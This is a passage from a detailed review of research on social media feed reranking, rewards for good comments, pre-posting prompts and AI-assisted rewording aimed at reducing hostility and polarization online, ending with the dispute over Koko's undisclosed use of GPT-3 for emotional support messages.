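The paper's title describes reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", which holds for most of the feeds on X. On Facebook, the bridging feeds reduced the time people spent by about as large a share as hiding toxic posts did in the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues. Across the three platforms, the loss was about 2% and only borderline significant.

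### Demoting partisan hostility for a week

A more concentrated treatment on X had a larger effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people in the summer before the same election. They reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

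A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. It marked a post as hostile if the post expressed at least four of them. At the start, about 11% of the posts participants saw were hostile. Participants had ordinary feeds for three days. One experiment then moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day far down some participants' feeds, and they saw 91% fewer hostile posts than their control group. A parallel experiment added about 11 hostile posts a day from other participants' feeds, and those who received them saw 23% more hostile posts than a separate control group.

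Seeing fewer hostile posts for a week made people 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer, and seeing more made them 2.5 points cooler. Each result is only just significant, and the true warming could be as small as 0.15 points. But the effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and short surveys in the feed found changes of 3.2 and 2.6 points. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have been trying to give the answers the researchers wanted. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News, "We didn't remove anything", a choice the team made to avoid concerns about censorship.

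People whose feeds had fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, by 5 and 4 points out of 100. People whose feeds had more hostile posts reported increases of similar size. Neither group felt calmer or more excited than its control group. In a final survey about the whole week, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in any emotion. If the relief lasts only as long as the scrolling, a questionnaire about the past two weeks would probably not detect it, which may be one reason Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being.

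The two trials' thermometer results, 2.1 and 1.5 points, measure different changes, although Stray and colleagues take their similarity as a sign that the finding can be repeated. The first is a change in warmth towards the other party, and the second is a change in the gap in warmth between the two parties. If about half of the narrowing in that gap came from warmer feelings towards opponents, the second trial's comparable figure would be under one point.

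A difference in exposure could explain much of the contrast. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people whose feeds contained a fair amount of politics and told them to use X every day, and only in a browser. These participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, while those in the larger trial averaged under nine minutes a day in their browsers across all three platforms. The shorter experiment also surveyed people the day after it ended, so it did not measure whether the warmth would have lasted until the election.

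It also did not test promotion. It shows that people feel warmer towards their opponents when they see less hostility between parties, which is stronger evidence for the feed that demoted hostile items than for the one that only promoted constructive ones.

Its effect on engagement is uncertain. The 2024 version reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but according to The Decoder, people with cleaner feeds in the published study spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts as a whole drew more than the rest of the feed.

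### Why chronological feeds changed so little

During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta tested several changes to the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users: showing the newest posts first instead of ranking them, removing reshared posts, showing less from like-minded sources, and removing political advertisements. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes measurably affected polarization or other political attitudes.

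According to commentary published by Science Media Centre Spain, the result from X appears to contradict this research, which had the platform's approval. The contradiction is weaker than it looks because the experiments changed different things. A chronological feed still shows hostile posts from the accounts someone follows, and a feed with fewer posts from like-minded sources is not necessarily friendlier.

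*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a further explanation. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, chosen at random. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed before and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment tested the effects of both starting and stopping use of the ranked feed.

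People who moved to the ranked feed used X 0.14 SD more, and their views on policy and current events became 0.12 SD more conservative. For example, they were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who moved off the ranked feed did not become less conservative.

The ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed and 27% more from political activists. Some of the people who moved to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and people still follow the same accounts when they leave that feed. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had moved to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. Most participants in the Meta experiments had presumably used a ranked feed for years, so they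 would still have followed the accounts it had led them to after it was turned off. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the study did not measure, such as a stronger desire for control.

If this explanation is right, a prosocial feed may do less for people who have long followed angry accounts than for new users who haven't chosen whom to follow yet. Neither browser-extension trial compared these two groups.

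The study found no change in affective polarization or well-being in either direction. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, readers did feel worse about the other side after reading tweets from the engagement feed, but the audit measured their feelings immediately afterward, and such feelings may fade. The published p-values also imply that the study could easily have missed a change of around 0.03 SD, roughly the size of the combined effect in the five-feed trial.

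### What might happen across a whole platform

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team argues in its account of the results that the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such a feed for everyone. The platform could also change what people see on their phones. People who became less polarized would share less polarizing material with their friends. Journalists, politicians and other creators would have a reason to write more constructively, because those posts would reach more readers.

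The effect might have been larger if participants' phone feeds had changed too. All participants said they did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. If the effect grows in proportion to how much of a person's feed changes, then changing the phone feed as well would double it, from 0.027 to about 0.05 SD, for someone who does half of their browsing on a computer. For someone at the 30% minimum, it would rise to 0.09 SD. Piccardi and colleagues studied heavier users and found a larger effect, which makes some growth of this kind plausible, but even 0.09 SD would be small.

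Any larger gain would have to come from changes in what friends share and creators write, and the trial offers no direct evidence about either. It changed the feeds of scattered volunteers, whose friends kept seeing and sharing the same posts as before. Creators had no reason to write differently for fewer than 10,000 people. There is some evidence that they would respond to a platform-wide change. Political parties told Facebook that they had become more negative after it changed its ranking in 2018. A feed that rewarded constructive posts might encourage the opposite, but nobody has yet tested whether that would work equally well.

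A recent change at X suggests how much a company can change what users see by adjusting its own ranking. Nikita Bier, formerly its head of product, said that the ranking's predictions of who would reply had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts designed to make them angry). According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said that X had made predicted replies count fifteen times as much if the post came from a friend, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. If so, the reduction for all X users was about the same as with the extension that cut hostile posts by 91%. However, his statement included no supporting figures, and it concerned what people saw rather than how they felt about their opponents.

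Effects could also shrink if a whole platform adopted the change. Participants earned money for staying in the trial, but ordinary users who found their feeds a little worse could switch to another setting or app. The people most drawn to conflict might leave first, and the remaining users would then see less hostility even though nobody had changed their mind.

The team describes the effects of a change in ranking as permanent and potentially compounding. Other ways of reducing polarization, such as a conversation or a video, lower it by an average of 5.4 thermometer points, but that effect wears off. A changed feed keeps working every day at almost no extra cost per person. However, the trial's last survey took place after three to four months, while people's feeds were still changed, and the team does not report that the effect was growing. To measure the indirect effects, researchers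 would have to change the feeds of whole groups of connected people and compare them with similar groups whose feeds were left alone. That would require either a platform's cooperation or an open network such as Bluesky.

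## Likes, awards and other rewards for good comments

Writers may never notice that a ranking has moved their kind comment up the page, but likes, badges and thanks go directly to them. Ordinary users and moderators can give these rewards without changing the ranking. The rewards are a form of positive reinforcement, in which a person repeats a behaviour because something pleasant followed it. Positive reinforcement has worked well in workplaces, classrooms and sports training. Online, the evidence that rewards bring some people back is much stronger than the evidence that they lead people to write better comments.

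### How a reward can work

Suppose the newspaper that hosts the cycle-lane thread puts a "Staff pick" badge on Dina's suggestion of two loading bays. Dina may be pleased and write more comments like it. A private thank-you would affect only Dina, but readers who see the badge may copy her, which psychologists call vicarious reinforcement. If the site also moves picked comments to the top, more people will read hers, and the thread may become friendlier even if Dina never returns.

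Bystanders seem more likely to imitate good behaviour when it comes from people with authority, such as moderators. *Creator Hearts* (Choi, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found this among viewers on the live-streaming site Twitch.

*Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* draws three conditions for success from behavioural psychology. Contingency means that the reward follows only the desired behaviour. If Dina gets as many likes for a joke about the mayor as for her comment about loading bays, she learns little about which kind of comment to write again. Immediacy means that the reward comes quickly, while she still remembers what she did. Satiation means that a reward becomes less effective with repetition, so her tenth badge matters less to her than her first.

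Likes arrive quickly, but they are plentiful and their criteria are unclear. People give them for wit and popular opinions, which partly explains why Goyal and colleagues found that votes are a poor indicator of how supportive a post is. An editor's badge is rarer and has clearer criteria, but it may take hours to arrive.

### Upvotes on Reddit

*Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* studied 11 million Reddit posts from the summer of 2020. It compared people whose post scored in the top quarter of its community that month with people whose post scored in the bottom half. Within each community, it grouped people who seemed equally likely to score well, based on the age of their accounts, the wording of the post, and, over the previous two weeks, how often they had posted, how well those posts had scored and how many of them moderators had removed.

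They then measured how each group changed over the following two weeks:

effect = (recipients after − recipients before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

If the recipients' average score rose from 20 to 33 while the comparison group's rose from 20 to 21, the effect would be 13 − 1 = 12 points. The subtraction removes anything that raised everyone's scores, such as a surge of new members.

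| Outcome over the next two weeks | Change after a highly upvoted post | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of later posts | +57% | 0.14 SD |
| Posts per day | +2.2% | 0.04 SD |
| Posts removed by moderators per day | −2.6% | −0.02 SD |

The last two changes are tiny. Someone who posts once a day would write one extra post in about six weeks, and someone whose posts moderators often remove would lose about one fewer in forty. Both changes were larger for newer accounts, whose later posts also stayed closer in content to the post that had done well.

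The study also covered gold, an award that users paid to give. Receiving gold raised later scores by 19%, but its effects mostly faded within two weeks. Scores and posting rates were still higher two weeks after a highly upvoted post, perhaps because each success brought more upvotes. Reddit dropped its awards in September 2023 and brought them back, without gold, in May 2024 after users asked for them.

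The 57% probably overstates the effect of upvotes on a writer, because it measures popularity, and popular posts can attract more upvotes simply by being popular. The researchers cite an experiment in which posts that started with extra upvotes ended with more upvotes and replies. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes earlier work in which people who could see previous ratings tended to rate the same way. A writer's later posts may also score well because readers now recognise the name, or because the writer has found a type of joke that works.

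Another problem is that the researchers included only people with no top-quarter post in the previous two weeks. Suppose Priya normally reaches the top quarter with four posts in ten and Tom with one in ten. Neither does so for two weeks, so they look alike. Then Priya has a top-quarter post and Tom doesn't. Afterwards both return to their usual rates, and Priya's scores seem to have risen because of that post, although the upvotes changed nothing. This is regression to the mean. Matching people on their recent scores cannot remove it, because those two weeks hid the difference between them. It could also explain why people who had already been scoring well gained less, which the researchers attribute to satiation.

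Regression to the mean is a less obvious explanation for the fall in removals. Moderators may also be more lenient towards popular posts, though the researchers cite conflicting evidence on this. But the average may understate the effect of votes on people who noticed them. Outsiders cannot see when votes arrive, so the researchers had to assume that people noticed them, and many may not have. The researchers call for true experiments to settle the matter.

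### Creator hearts and editors' picks

On YouTube, a video's creator can put a publicly visible heart on a viewer's comment. Choi and colleagues matched 11,196 hearted comments from late 2023 with comments without hearts that were similar in age, position, likes, replies and channel size. On channels with 100,000 to a million subscribers, the hearted comment got more likes than its match in 42% of pairs and fewer in 17%. It finished higher on the page in 48% of pairs and lower in 41%. In most pairs, both comments had the same number of replies, but when the numbers differed, the hearted comment usually had fewer.

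YouTube's ranking favours hearted comments, so the extra likes may have come from the better position as much as from the creator's approval. Either way, creators can use hearts to make supportive comments more prominent and help them set the tone of a thread.

The timing of hearts also seemed to matter. When a creator hearted a comment within an hour of publishing a video, the video had 22% more comments twelve hours later than similar videos without an early heart (plausible range 6% to 38%). When the researchers widened the window to six hours or longer, they could no longer detect an effect. But a creator reading comments in the first hour may also be answering them, which could itself attract comments. The researchers did not analyse what the comments said, so the additional ones could have been kind, rude or pointless.

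Research on the *New York Times* does measure comment quality. The newspaper's moderators award a "Times Pick" badge to comments they find especially interesting or thoughtful. In *The Role of New York Times Picks in Comment Quality and Engagement*, Wang and Diakopoulos examined 13 million comments published between 2007 and 2015, of which 2.5% were Picks. They trained software to estimate how likely a comment was to become a Pick and used this probability as a quality score. They then compared people who received their first Pick with people who wrote an equally good comment but never received a Pick.

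The median quality score rose from 0.353 for the comment before a person's first Pick to 0.363 for the comment after it, while quality fell slightly in the comparison group. The gain was about a fifteenth of the difference between the average Pick (0.50) and the average for other comments (0.35), and it had disappeared by the sixth comment. Gains after a second and third Pick were smaller, as expected if people respond less to a reward each time they receive it (satiation). People who received a Pick for one of their first two comments also came back sooner.

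These changes are small, but the *Times* did not email people about their Picks, so some recipients may never have known. The data also leave out rejected comments, which another study estimated at about one in seven.

Wang and Diakopoulos also found that people who replied to a Pick wrote slightly better comments than people who replied to something else, with median scores of 0.298 and 0.289. Most of this difference reflects the quality of the comment they were answering. The researchers estimate that the typical gap in quality between a Pick and another comment raises a reply's score nearly five times as much as the badge does. Thoughtful people may also choose to answer thoughtful comments, so this does not establish that readers learned from the example. It does suggest that showing good comments to more people may improve replies more than giving those comments a badge.

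### Thanks and awards on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors have taken part in randomized experiments, which avoid the problem of hidden differences between people. The site's "thanks" button sends a private message to someone who has made a useful edit, so any effect comes from the message and not from other people seeing it or from extra visibility.

Nate Matias of Cornell University and four colleagues studied 15,558 newcomers and experienced editors on the Arabic, German, Persian and Polish Wikipedias, according to Nieman Lab's *Giving thanks isn’t just for Turkey Day* (2020). They showed the edits of a randomly chosen half to volunteers. The Signpost (2020), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, reports that 334 experienced volunteers then decided whether to send thanks. The study therefore compares editors whom volunteers could thank with editors who were left alone. If volunteers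 didn't thank everyone in the first group, the effect of receiving thanks would be larger than the average difference between the two groups.

The share of editors still active after two weeks rose by an average of 2 percentage points, or one additional editor for every 50. On Arabic Wikipedia, for example, it rose from 11% to 13%. People in the test group also sent 43% more thanks to others, so being thanked may lead people to thank others. The researchers detected no change in time spent editing over six weeks, and thought any difference was probably under three minutes a week. An earlier study without random assignment had found that thanks strongly increased short-term activity. The Signpost notes this contrast, which is a reason to discount the larger effects reported in matched comparisons elsewhere.

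A more prominent reward had a larger effect. In a randomized experiment on German Wikipedia, 42% of newcomers who received a purely symbolic award were active a month later, compared with 35% of those who received none, and the gap lasted through the next year, according to *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026). The same paper also describes an approach that did not use rewards, a homepage with suggested tasks. In a trial with 244,060 newcomers across 27 Wikipedias, published in 2023, the homepage slightly increased the number who made a first edit but did not affect how many stayed, how much they contributed or the quality of their contributions.

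The thanks and award experiments are the strongest evidence that a small gesture can change what someone does weeks later. But they studied people editing an encyclopedia, which differs from commenting on a stranger's post, and they measured whether editors came back, not whether they became kinder or more thoughtful.

### Studies in which praise did little

Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, found no sign that votes improve comments. They examined 42 million comments and 140 million votes on CNN, Breitbart, a gaming site and a site about Korean entertainment. They used software to estimate the quality of each comment from its wording alone. They then paired people who had written equally good comments, where one comment's share of upvotes was in the site's top quarter and the other's was in the bottom quarter.

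The quality of writers' next three comments did not change consistently after praise. It fell after downvotes, and the downvoted writers also began to downvote other people more. The software that rated quality accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in human ratings, so it could have missed a slight improvement after praise, although it did detect the decline after downvotes.

Cheng and colleagues found that people posted 20% more often after praise and 15% less often after receiving no feedback, although they write in their summary that praise did not encourage people to write more. However, people posted 30% more often after downvotes, so posting increased most among those whose comments were getting worse.

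*What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a recent study that also found that downvoted people post more, but with a milder tone. Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days. People who attract downvotes may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers compared losses of karma (a user's public reputation score) that were equal in size but not equally noticeable. For example, a fall from 101 to 99 looks worse than a fall from 102 to 100. People who had the more noticeable fall posted more afterwards, until their karma recovered, and they did not abandon the communities where they had lost it.

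The researchers measured tone with software that scores how emotionally intense a text is. After an intense comment fell below zero points, its writer tended to be less intense the next time they mentioned the topic than after their other comments that lost points without crossing zero. The researchers found no evidence of an equivalent effect from positive feedback, according to the University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension*, which describes an earlier version of the study.

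This is unsurprising, because an upvote gives someone who has written an angry comment no reason to calm down. The finding is also narrower than it sounds, because intensity is different from hostility ("I adore this bakery" is intense but not hostile) and people who never returned to the topic could not show a change. The researchers leave open whether the result would hold for politics or religion, where a platform would most want it to hold.

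### Why the results differ

The apparent benefit of praise depends on what researchers compare it with. Cheng and colleagues found that people who receive no feedback tend to leave, and that both upvotes and downvotes keep them posting. Zhu, Khern-am-nuai and Yu (2023), in *Negative Peer Feedback and User Content Generation*, likewise found that negative feedback kept restaurant reviewers on a site better than no feedback. Praise therefore seems useful compared with silence, but has little apparent advantage over criticism. In the matched study of Reddit, the comparison group's posts had scored in the bottom half, and many had probably drawn little response, so part of the apparent benefit of upvotes may reflect the harm of being ignored.

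The strength of the reward differed as well. On CNN, 82% of all votes were upvotes, and a comment counted as highly praised only if all its votes were upvotes, so high praise differed little from the usual response. The people in the matched CNN comparison had also written about 600 comments each on average, so they were used to being upvoted. A first Times Pick or a first award on Wikipedia is a rarer sign of approval, and it often goes to someone unsure whether they are welcome. This fits the larger gains among newcomers on Reddit and the weaker effect of later Picks.

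The studies also measured different things, so both findings about downvotes could be true. A later post can earn a higher score without being better written, and a comment can become milder but also duller. *Fewer Reviews but Better Content* (Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) gives some support to Cheng and colleagues. It found that people wrote fewer but better reviews when a restaurant review platform turned off downvotes. However, restaurant reviews are seldom replies to an opponent, so the result may not apply to arguments.

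On this evidence, a site would do best to focus its rewards on good early comments from newcomers, give them promptly, and keep them rare enough to be valued. Cheng and colleagues suggest ignoring poor comments instead of downvoting them. That makes sense for dull or irritating comments, but not for abuse.

### Helping moderators find comments to reward

Volunteer moderators on Reddit work from a queue of posts that users have reported or software has flagged, so they mostly see problem posts. The Positive Queue, a browser extension first presented in 2025 and described in *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, adds tools to this queue for finding and rewarding good contributions.

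The extension predicts how likely each post or comment is to score in the top quarter of its community and labels it on a scale from "highly undesirable" to "highly desirable". Moderators can sort and filter by this prediction, by actual score, or by the age of the writer's account, which makes newcomers easier to find. They can then give a contribution an award, click "Curate" to add it to a weekly "best of" thread, or click "Explain" to post a reply saying what was good about it.

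The predictions are only moderately accurate, with an average AUC of 0.75 for posts and 0.60 for comments, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. They also have the same weakness as upvotes, because they estimate what will be popular.

Five moderators each tried the tool for an hour on copies of communities they run. They used the predictions to narrow the list and then relied on their own judgement. Of the 13 posts they thought worth rewarding, four were labelled "undesirable" or "highly undesirable". Two of the moderators saw the most value in posts where the prediction and the real response differed. A post that the tool predicted would do well but that few people had noticed might be what one moderator called an "undervalued gem". Rewarding such posts would encourage people who had received few votes.

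The moderators liked Curate best and had doubts about Explain. Some thought that public replies would clutter the discussion, and one feared that users would argue with the moderator or "downvote the hell out of it". They suggested using a tag, a private message, or a label that appears when a reader points at the badge instead. A private message would avoid the arguments, but bystanders would learn nothing from it. One moderator wanted praise to come from the whole team, to avoid accusations of favouritism.

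The researchers had approached 49 teams with more than 2,000 moderators between them, so the five who took part were probably keener on praise than most moderators. No real user received a reward during the test, and it is still unknown whether the tool would change how a community behaves. The tool would also add to the work of unpaid volunteers, although all five saw ways to use it for catching rule-breakers.

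### A "respect" button

A like usually signals agreement, which discourages people from rewarding a fair comment by an opponent. Changing the word on the button might help. The Center for Media Engagement's *Engagement Buttons* describes a 2013 experiment in which 780 Americans read a news article followed by eight comments, four leaning left and four leaning right. A randomly chosen third of the participants saw a "Like" button beside each comment, a third saw "Recommend" and a third saw "Respect".

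On one article, about gay rights, readers clicked "Respect" on comments in favour 1.69 times on average, compared with 1.02 for "Like" and 1.13 for "Recommend", whatever their own views. Supporters of gay rights were also more willing to click "Respect" than "Like" on comments against, though this difference was only borderline significant. The other article was about laws that let employees keep their jobs without paying union dues. The button's wording made no difference to clicks on comments against these laws. On comments in favour, opponents of the laws clicked "Respect" more often than "Like", which narrowed the gap between opponents and supporters.

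*Like, Recommend, or Respect?*, the journal version of the research by Stroud, Muddiman and Scacco, claims an effect only "in some instances". Participants also had to stay on the comments for at least 30 seconds, whereas a busy reader might not notice the button's wording. TribTalk, a nonpartisan opinion site, adopted the "Respect" button in 2014. Stroud (2014) welcomed the decision but warned that the button was not a cure-all, since some political comments will never seem respectable to the other side.

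The experiment recorded readers' clicks but did not follow the writers, so it does not show whether respect from an opponent encourages better comments than a like from a friend. A button that people will press for an opponent could also supply more of the approval from both sides that systems such as Community Notes need to identify common ground.

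## Prompts and writing help before a comment is posted

Writers receive likes and awards only after other people have read their comments. A site can also show them a message earlier, when they enter a discussion, start typing or press "Post". Most of these messages are nudges, which steer a choice without forbidding any option.

### Five kinds of prompt

Suppose Gary opens the cycle-lane thread and starts to write that anyone who supports the lane is an idiot. The site could show him any of the following.

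| Prompt | What Gary might see | What the site hopes to change |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the rules | "We remove insults. Our moderators welcome disagreement." | What he knows about the rules, and how safe newcomers feel |
| Norm message | "Most people here stay polite when they disagree." | His idea of what others do or approve of |
| Request to reconsider | "Want to look at this again before you post?" | How fast he acts while angry |
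| Appeal to empathy | "The shop's owner will read this." | How much he thinks about the other person |
| Suggested rewording | "I can see why cyclists like the lane, but I think it has hurt the shops." | His wording, but not his opinion |

A request to reconsider is mainly a deterrent. The other four can also lead people to write comments they otherwise wouldn't have, which makes them more useful for promoting supportive comments.

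### Posting the rules

Showing newcomers a list of rules may encourage them to comment, even though the list looks like a deterrent. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* gives two reasons: newcomers who have seen the rules are more confident that their comment will fit in and that nobody will abuse them for it.

*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a test on r/science, a Reddit community that then had 13.5 million subscribers. Over 29 days, Matias pinned a message to the top of some of its 2,190 new discussions. The message, quoted in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice, and ended, "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion."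 The moderators altered their own pages so that they could not tell which discussions carried the message, which kept them from judging comments there more kindly.

Newcomers wrote 70% more comments where the rules were posted, and the chance that a newcomer's comment would follow the rules rose by about 8 percentage points, from 52.5% to roughly 61%. Suppose a discussion would normally attract ten comments from newcomers, and about five would stay up. With the rules posted, it would attract 17, and moderators would keep about ten and remove seven. The community would get twice as many acceptable comments, but its moderators would also have more to remove, as Matias acknowledges.

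His software could observe only people who commented, so it could not show whether the rules made the same people behave better or attracted better-behaved people. This hardly matters for promoting supportive comments, since either would improve the discussion. A bigger limitation is that he counted every removed comment, so some of the improvement may have come from fewer jokes rather than less abuse.

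In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) recruited 520 Americans to discuss politics for four weeks in six private Reddit communities. They reminded members of two communities to stay civil, respectful and on topic, but the reminders neither evened out participation nor reduced toxicity. Toxicity was already very low, though, members mostly agreed with each other, and two communities are too few to detect a modest effect. People who never commented were more likely than others to see the discussions as toxic and disrespectful, which supports part of the reasoning behind posted rules.

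*Promoting Online Civility Through Platform Architecture* (Kim, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with Nextdoor in which randomly chosen new groups showed each new member a page with four short guidelines. Members reported 0.33% of comments in these groups, compared with 0.72% in groups without guidelines. But when students rated a sample of 2,000 comments without knowing the purpose of each group, they classed slightly fewer as civil in the groups with guidelines (53.8% against 58.8%) and found no significant difference in incivility. Perhaps the guidelines changed what members chose to report more than what they wrote. The report rates are also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives an overall rate of 0.2%, which is lower than the rate for either set of groups.

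### Reminding people of norms and of each other

In psychology, descriptive norms are what other people do, and injunctive norms are what other people approve of. A personal norm is what someone believes is right regardless of others. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) compared messages about these three norms with four other messages, which asked people to let their negative emotions cool, think rationally, consider other people's point of view, or consider their own reputation.

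In one experiment, 4,081 Americans scrolled through 14 posts on subjects such as abortion, gun control and vaccination in a realistic imitation of Facebook's newsfeed. Each person first saw one of seven messages, or none. A separate group had rated the posts from 0 to 10 for how abusive and hateful they were. Participants could react, comment or share, and the researchers measured engagement as the total number of these actions.

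No message significantly reduced engagement with harmful posts. But the norm messages increased engagement with harmless ones. These are the statistical model's predictions for the two ends of the scale:

| Actions per ten posts | No message | Descriptive norm |
|---|---|---|
| Most harmless posts | 1.65 | 2.77 |
| Most harmful posts | 1.15 | 1.14 |

The rise for harmless posts is 68%. The injunctive message raised it to 2.42 and the personal message to 2.24. The injunctive message also raised likes for the most harmless posts by 70%, from 1.27 to 2.16 per ten.

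The descriptive message failed to deter people from engaging with harmful posts, but it may have worked as promotion because most posts are harmless. In a feed of 900 harmless posts and 100 harmful ones, at the rates in the table, harmful posts would receive about 7% of all engagement without a message and about 4% with the descriptive one, even though nobody had engaged with them any less. A ranking based on engagement might then show the harmless posts to more people. A company would also have less reason to resist a message that increases activity than one that reduces it.

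This result is only indirect evidence about supportive comments, because the increase came mainly from likes and a harmless post need not be a kind one. The researchers had planned to test whether each message worked differently on harmful and harmless posts, but they separated the two effects only in an exploratory analysis. Participants read an instruction and acted on it minutes later, in a feed where nobody could reply to them. The descriptive message asked participants to consider what they believed others would do but did not tell them how others behaved, so the study did not test a message such as "Most people here stay polite".

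The appeal to empathy had little effect by itself. It raised engagement with the most harmless posts, but the result was not statistically significant after correcting for testing several messages. More specific appeals may work better. Celadin and colleagues cite an experiment in which messages that evoked empathy and pointed out a post's possible consequences led people to respond more empathically to cyberbullying. Kim and colleagues cite another that replaced the usual puzzle for proving a visitor is human with one designed to put people in a good mood. Comments on heated political threads then became more positive and sociable.

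### Asking people to reconsider

From February to April 2021, Twitter tested a prompt for people who sometimes post while angry and regret it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes the test. When someone pressed "Reply" to post a message that Twitter's software classified as offensive, a box showed the message with buttons to send, edit or delete it. Twitter randomly assigned 219,052 people either to see these prompts, up to twice a day, or never to see them.

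People in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies over the six weeks, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. Their total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompts did not seem to discourage them from replying in general.

When prompted, people sent 69% of the replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. In a sample of 100 edited replies, 37 had become less offensive, for instance because the writer had removed an insult. Another 18 only disguised a swear word with asterisks or a similar trick, 23 were as offensive as before because nothing important had changed, and three were more offensive. About one prompt in six therefore led someone to withhold a reply or soften it. The prompts were not intended to make replies kinder, and nobody measured whether people wrote kinder ones.

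The prompts also had a small effect on strangers' answers to the prompted replies, 2.9% of which were offensive, compared with 3.1% for the control group.

Twitter funded this trial and employed all three researchers, so it is not independent, but the researchers published the design, the counts and the unfavourable details. The company's announcement was much less detailed. MPR News' *Want to send a mean tweet?* (2021) reports Twitter's statement that 34% of people revised or withheld a reply when prompted, and that they later composed about 11% fewer offensive replies. The first figure is close to the trial's 31%. But "revised" includes adding asterisks as well as apologising, and readers of the announcement could not have known that most revisions were no improvement.

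The same problem affects Nextdoor's figures. Nextdoor (2019) introduced its Kindness Reminder in the United States. The reminder appears when a member is about to post a potentially hurtful reply, links to the guidelines, and lets the member edit or withhold the reply. Nextdoor reports that people did so 35% of the time in 2021 and 36% in 2022, when it also added a warning for people about to join a heated thread. Since 2023, a version with generative AI has suggested more constructive wording. Nextdoor (2024) reports that 26% of people who saw a suggestion used it, and that the two versions together reduced the creation of rule-breaking content by 15%.

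That 15% would be more than twice the effect of Twitter's prompt, but the company's announcement doesn't mention a control group or explain how the company calculated the number. The company also took the fact that only 0.16% of people gave feedback on the AI version as a sign of high satisfaction, though most people ignore feedback forms whatever they think.

### Help with finding the words

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested whether a language model could help people who know their comment is harsh but cannot think of another way to put it. In October 2022 they paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws for online chats. In about two-thirds of the chats, the model regularly showed one person three rewordings of a message before it was sent. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's right to a different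 view ("I can see you care a lot about this issue"), and one was simply more polite. The writer could pick one, edit it, or send the original.

Writers accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. Their partners rated the conversation about 4 points higher out of 100 than people in ordinary chats did, chiefly because they felt more understood and respected. The partners also became about 2.5 points more willing to hear out opponents in general, and about 6 points more willing when the chat was long enough for four rounds of suggestions. The writers did not enjoy the conversation significantly more. Views on gun laws shifted no more than in ordinary chats, which the researchers welcomed because they wanted to improve the tone without persuading anyone.

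*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and Miner, 2022) tested HAILEY, a program that gave volunteers feedback as they replied to people who had asked for emotional support. Replies written with its help were 19.6% more empathic overall. The volunteers also felt more capable afterwards and did not depend on it too heavily.

Both studies used language models far weaker than today's, so they are poor evidence of how good the suggestions could now be. They are more useful for understanding what people do with suggestions, but they don't establish how a reader would feel on learning that software had helped write the comment.

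### The dispute over Koko

Koko is a non-profit service where people ask strangers for emotional support. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that it had used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to help support about 4,000 people. Helpers could have the software draft a reply, then edit, send or reject it. This produced around 30,000 messages. According to Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), Morris reported that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages from humans alone, and that response times halved to under a minute. But he wrote that once people learned a machine had helped, "it didn't work". Koko withdrew the feature.

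Critics objected that people in distress had not agreed to take part in an experiment. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* reports that Art Caplan, a medical ethicist at New York University, said it was highly unethical if Koko had not obtained consent. He also wanted an independent committee to review any such study. New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* found no sign that a committee had reviewed Koko's. Morris believed informed consent rules did not apply, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use*.

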